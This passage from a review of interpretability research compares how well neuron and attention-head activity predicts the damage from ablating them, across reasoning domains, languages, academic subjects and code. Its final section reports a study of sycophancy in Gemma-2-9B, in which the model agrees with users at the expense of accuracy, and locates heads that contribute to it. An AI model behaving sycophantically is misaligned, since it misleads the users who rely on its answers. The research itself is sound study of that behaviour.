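| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These drops are measured within the neurons' own domain. Mean and zero ablation did between 12% and 43% of the damage in the first column, but still harmed that domain more than the others. The drops in the first column are much larger because the replacement carries information about the wrong answer and pushes the model towards it. The 25.9-point figure therefore overstates what the models would lose if these neurons stopped working. These neurons are very different from keystone neurons, whose removal takes out every tested ability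 at once.

Similar wording might also explain part of the selectivity. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, so neurons that process the template would affect all seven. Han and colleagues checked this by measuring the overlap between the neurons chosen for different tasks, which averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers corrected for prompt similarity, but the effect was much weaker under the strictest correction than under the others. In GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, the same method separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

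None of this shows that response selectivity predicts damage, because Han and colleagues chose the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron active on every prompt could still be chosen for arithmetic if its activation changed with the numbers and the answer depended on that change.

### The dispute over language neurons

LAPE chooses neurons by their response, but its critics argue that the model hardly depends on these neurons. This finding comes from *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), and *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) repeats it.

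Le and Li worked with LLaMA2-7B in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Their own method, CRANE, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the output on each text. It then picks the neurons whose contributions R have a high kurtosis in one language:

kurtosis = E[ (R − μ)⁴ ] / σ⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. A high value means that the neuron contributes little to most texts and a great deal to a few. Le and Li zeroed the chosen neurons and tested the model in the target language, then did the same with equally many neurons chosen by LAPE or at random:

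| Target language and test | Intact | LAPE | CRANE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, MMLU | 45.8% | 45.8% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| Chinese, C-Eval | 34.7% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| Vietnamese, Belebele | 37.2% | 38.3% | 22.3% | 36.0% |

Zeroing LAPE neurons did less harm than zeroing random ones in all three languages, possibly because LAPE neurons are inactive most of the time, whereas a random neuron may be active on every text. The LAPE neurons were unnecessary, at least on these tests.

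The evidence that CRANE finds better specialists is weaker. Its Chinese neurons also mattered less than random ones, and zeroing them damaged English and Vietnamese more than Chinese. Zeroing its Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, but it also lowered English by 10.6 and Chinese by 6.5, a causal selectivity of only 1.7. For the English neurons, the selectivity was 1.4. When Le and Li zeroed the same English neurons in the chat version of the model, the Vietnamese answers worsened most. Another language model rated these answers 3.2 out of 10 on average, down from 7.0, compared with 4.9 after zeroing the Vietnamese neurons.

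Le and Li combine selectivity and size in a single score, LangSpec-F1:

precision = Δ_target / (Δ_target + largest Δ in another language)

recall = Δ_target / intact score

LangSpec-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where Δ is the drop in score, counted as zero if the score rises. CRANE's Vietnamese neurons have a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.40, which gives 0.47. LAPE's Chinese neurons have a precision of 1, because the other two scores rose slightly, but a recall of only 0.017, so they score 0.03. A score near zero can therefore mean that the damage was unselective or, as here, that there was hardly any damage.

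The tests also limit what Le and Li could detect. All three have four options per question, and the intact model scored less than 10 points above chance in Chinese, so damage from removing a Chinese specialist would be hard to detect. The tests also don't measure how well a model writes a language. Tang and colleagues had reported that switching off LAPE neurons harms the target language, but they measured perplexity. Armstrong and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as small, which is compatible with unchanged test scores.

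### A different way to measure the response

LAPE may discard too much of a neuron's response. Activations in many recent models can be negative as well as positive, and LAPE treats all negative values as inactivity. A neuron that is positive on nearly all text scores as unselective, even if its values are much higher in Japanese than in any other language.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations instead. For each neuron and each pair of languages k and m, it measures how far the two distributions of activation overlap:

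overlap(k, m) = ∫ min( f_k(v), f_m(v) ) dv

where f_k(v) is the density of activation v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its values never coincide. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, assigns the neuron to the smaller group, and keeps it only if the overlap between the groups is low enough.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages. They replaced each chosen neuron's activation with its average in the other languages and measured the rise in loss (the average negative log-likelihood per token) on Wikipedia text. Replacing the new method's 2,972 single-language neurons raised the loss in their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing LAPE's 4,587. In English, replacing LAPE's neurons did no measurable damage, as in Le and Li's experiment, while replacing the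 new method's neurons raised the loss by 1.47, more than quadrupling perplexity.

Dividing by the number of neurons can inflate a smaller set's score, because damage need not grow in proportion to the size of the set. But when the researchers gave both methods the same number of neurons, the new method's causal selectivity was still four to eight times LAPE's in this model.

Replacing the activations of the neurons that the new method assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01, compared with 0.33 for LAPE's neurons. But 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese belonged to groups that serve several languages, most often Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in the Chinese-Japanese group, which a search for single-language neurons would have missed, raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

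These neurons are specialists by their response, and removing them damages the model. So activity can predict damage if it is measured as more than on or off. Removing LAPE's neurons also did some damage by this test, since a rise of 0.33 in loss increases perplexity by about 39%. Part of the disagreement with Le and Li may therefore come from measuring loss instead of test scores.

### Languages and academic subjects

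Armstrong and colleagues found still larger effects with a simple measure of response. They recorded each MLP neuron's average activation size M_d in each domain d and computed

share_d = M_d / Σ_c M_c

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in each. The researchers first set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activation, because removing those harms every domain and would hide any selective damage. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured one domain, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

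The domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights:

| Model | Rise in loss, own domain | Rise in loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.37 | 0.006 |

The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58. This multiplied Chinese perplexity by more than 5,000, while the same ablation raised English perplexity by only about 1%. Zeroing only 2,293 neurons, or 0.5%, still raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09.

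Armstrong and colleagues sorted questions into four academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biology and medicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any subject, although about 1% did for languages and code. A simple classifier could still tell the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time, so the activations contain information about the subject even though no group of neurons is active mainly for one.

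Removing the neurons that slightly favour a subject lowered accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 on average in that subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others, beyond the damage from random removal. If these are fractions of 1, as accuracies usually are, the additional loss in the favoured subject was 12 to 18 percentage points. The damage is much less selective than for languages, with ratios of at most 2.4, but it isn't negligible. The paper describes the damage for subjects as flat, which seems too strong.

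Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on one mostly changes weights that the other doesn't use. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either changes many of the same weights. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and had to assume what was in the training data. Training otherwise identical models on different mixes of text would test the explanation directly.

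Armstrong and colleagues' result for subjects also seems to conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who found separate neurons for several kinds of reasoning in ordinary English. The models and tasks differ, and so do the methods for choosing neurons. Some neurons that are active on nearly all English text could affect the answer only in arithmetic. These neurons would have no preference by Armstrong and colleagues' measure, so a domain could have causal specialists without any response specialists.

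What neurons respond to predicts only part of the damage from removing them. For example, zeroing code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, whose maths problems are in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing English neurons had a smaller effect in all three models. In Qwen, zeroing random neurons happened to raise the score from 30.7% to 36.0%, so the drop from zeroing code neurons was 17.3 points relative to the random control but only 12 relative to the intact model. Comparing against the higher score therefore overstates the effect, although Armstrong and colleagues say it makes their estimate conservative.

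### Heads that only look selective

Attention heads allow a similar comparison, since an experimenter can see which tokens a head attends to and then ablate that head. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) did both to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play one of three characters, the first agreeing out of warmth, the second to win approval and the third to avoid conflict. They then presented each character, and a neutral one, with 948 situations involving social pressure.

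For 96 heads in six layers, they computed six measures of attention and output, such as how widely a head spreads its attention and how much of it goes to the description of the character. From these they predicted which heads would serve which kind of sycophancy, and ablated the heads to check. In the paper's labels, L30H13 is head 13 in layer 30:

| Head | What its activity suggested | Effect of ablation |
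|---|---|---|
| L18H12 | Selective for warmth | Selective for warmth |
| L30H15 | Selective for approval-seeking | Almost none |
| L30H13 | Selective for conflict avoidance | Almost none |
| L26H12 | Largest shift of attention for all three characters | Almost none |
| L30H7 | Nothing unusual on any of the six measures | 2.3 times as large for warmth as for the other two |

Zeroing L30H13 or L30H15 changed the model's next-token predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.00025 for every character. Jain and colleagues conclude that L26H12 shifts its attention because earlier layers have already encoded which character the model is playing. Nothing later in the model seems to depend on this shift.

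L30H7 is the opposite case, since only ablation revealed its preference for warmth. Jain and colleagues go further and call it the most sycophancy-specific head they tested, because of a second measure:

specificity = effect of zero ablation / effect of mean ablation

A high value means that zeroing a head has a far larger effect than replacing its output with an average. The average should then be a good substitute, as it was for the almost constant neuron. The high specificity of L30H7, between 13 and 23, therefore suggests that most of its contribution is constant. They instead read a high value as a sign that the head carries information an average can't replace. The comparison between characters doesn't depend on this measure and still supports a preference for warmth.

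Jain and colleagues also counted 26 of the 96 heads as causally selective for the warm character, meaning that ablating any one of them disrupted that character at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, but found none selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. None of these heads was close to critical, since ablating the ten highest-priority heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer's output.
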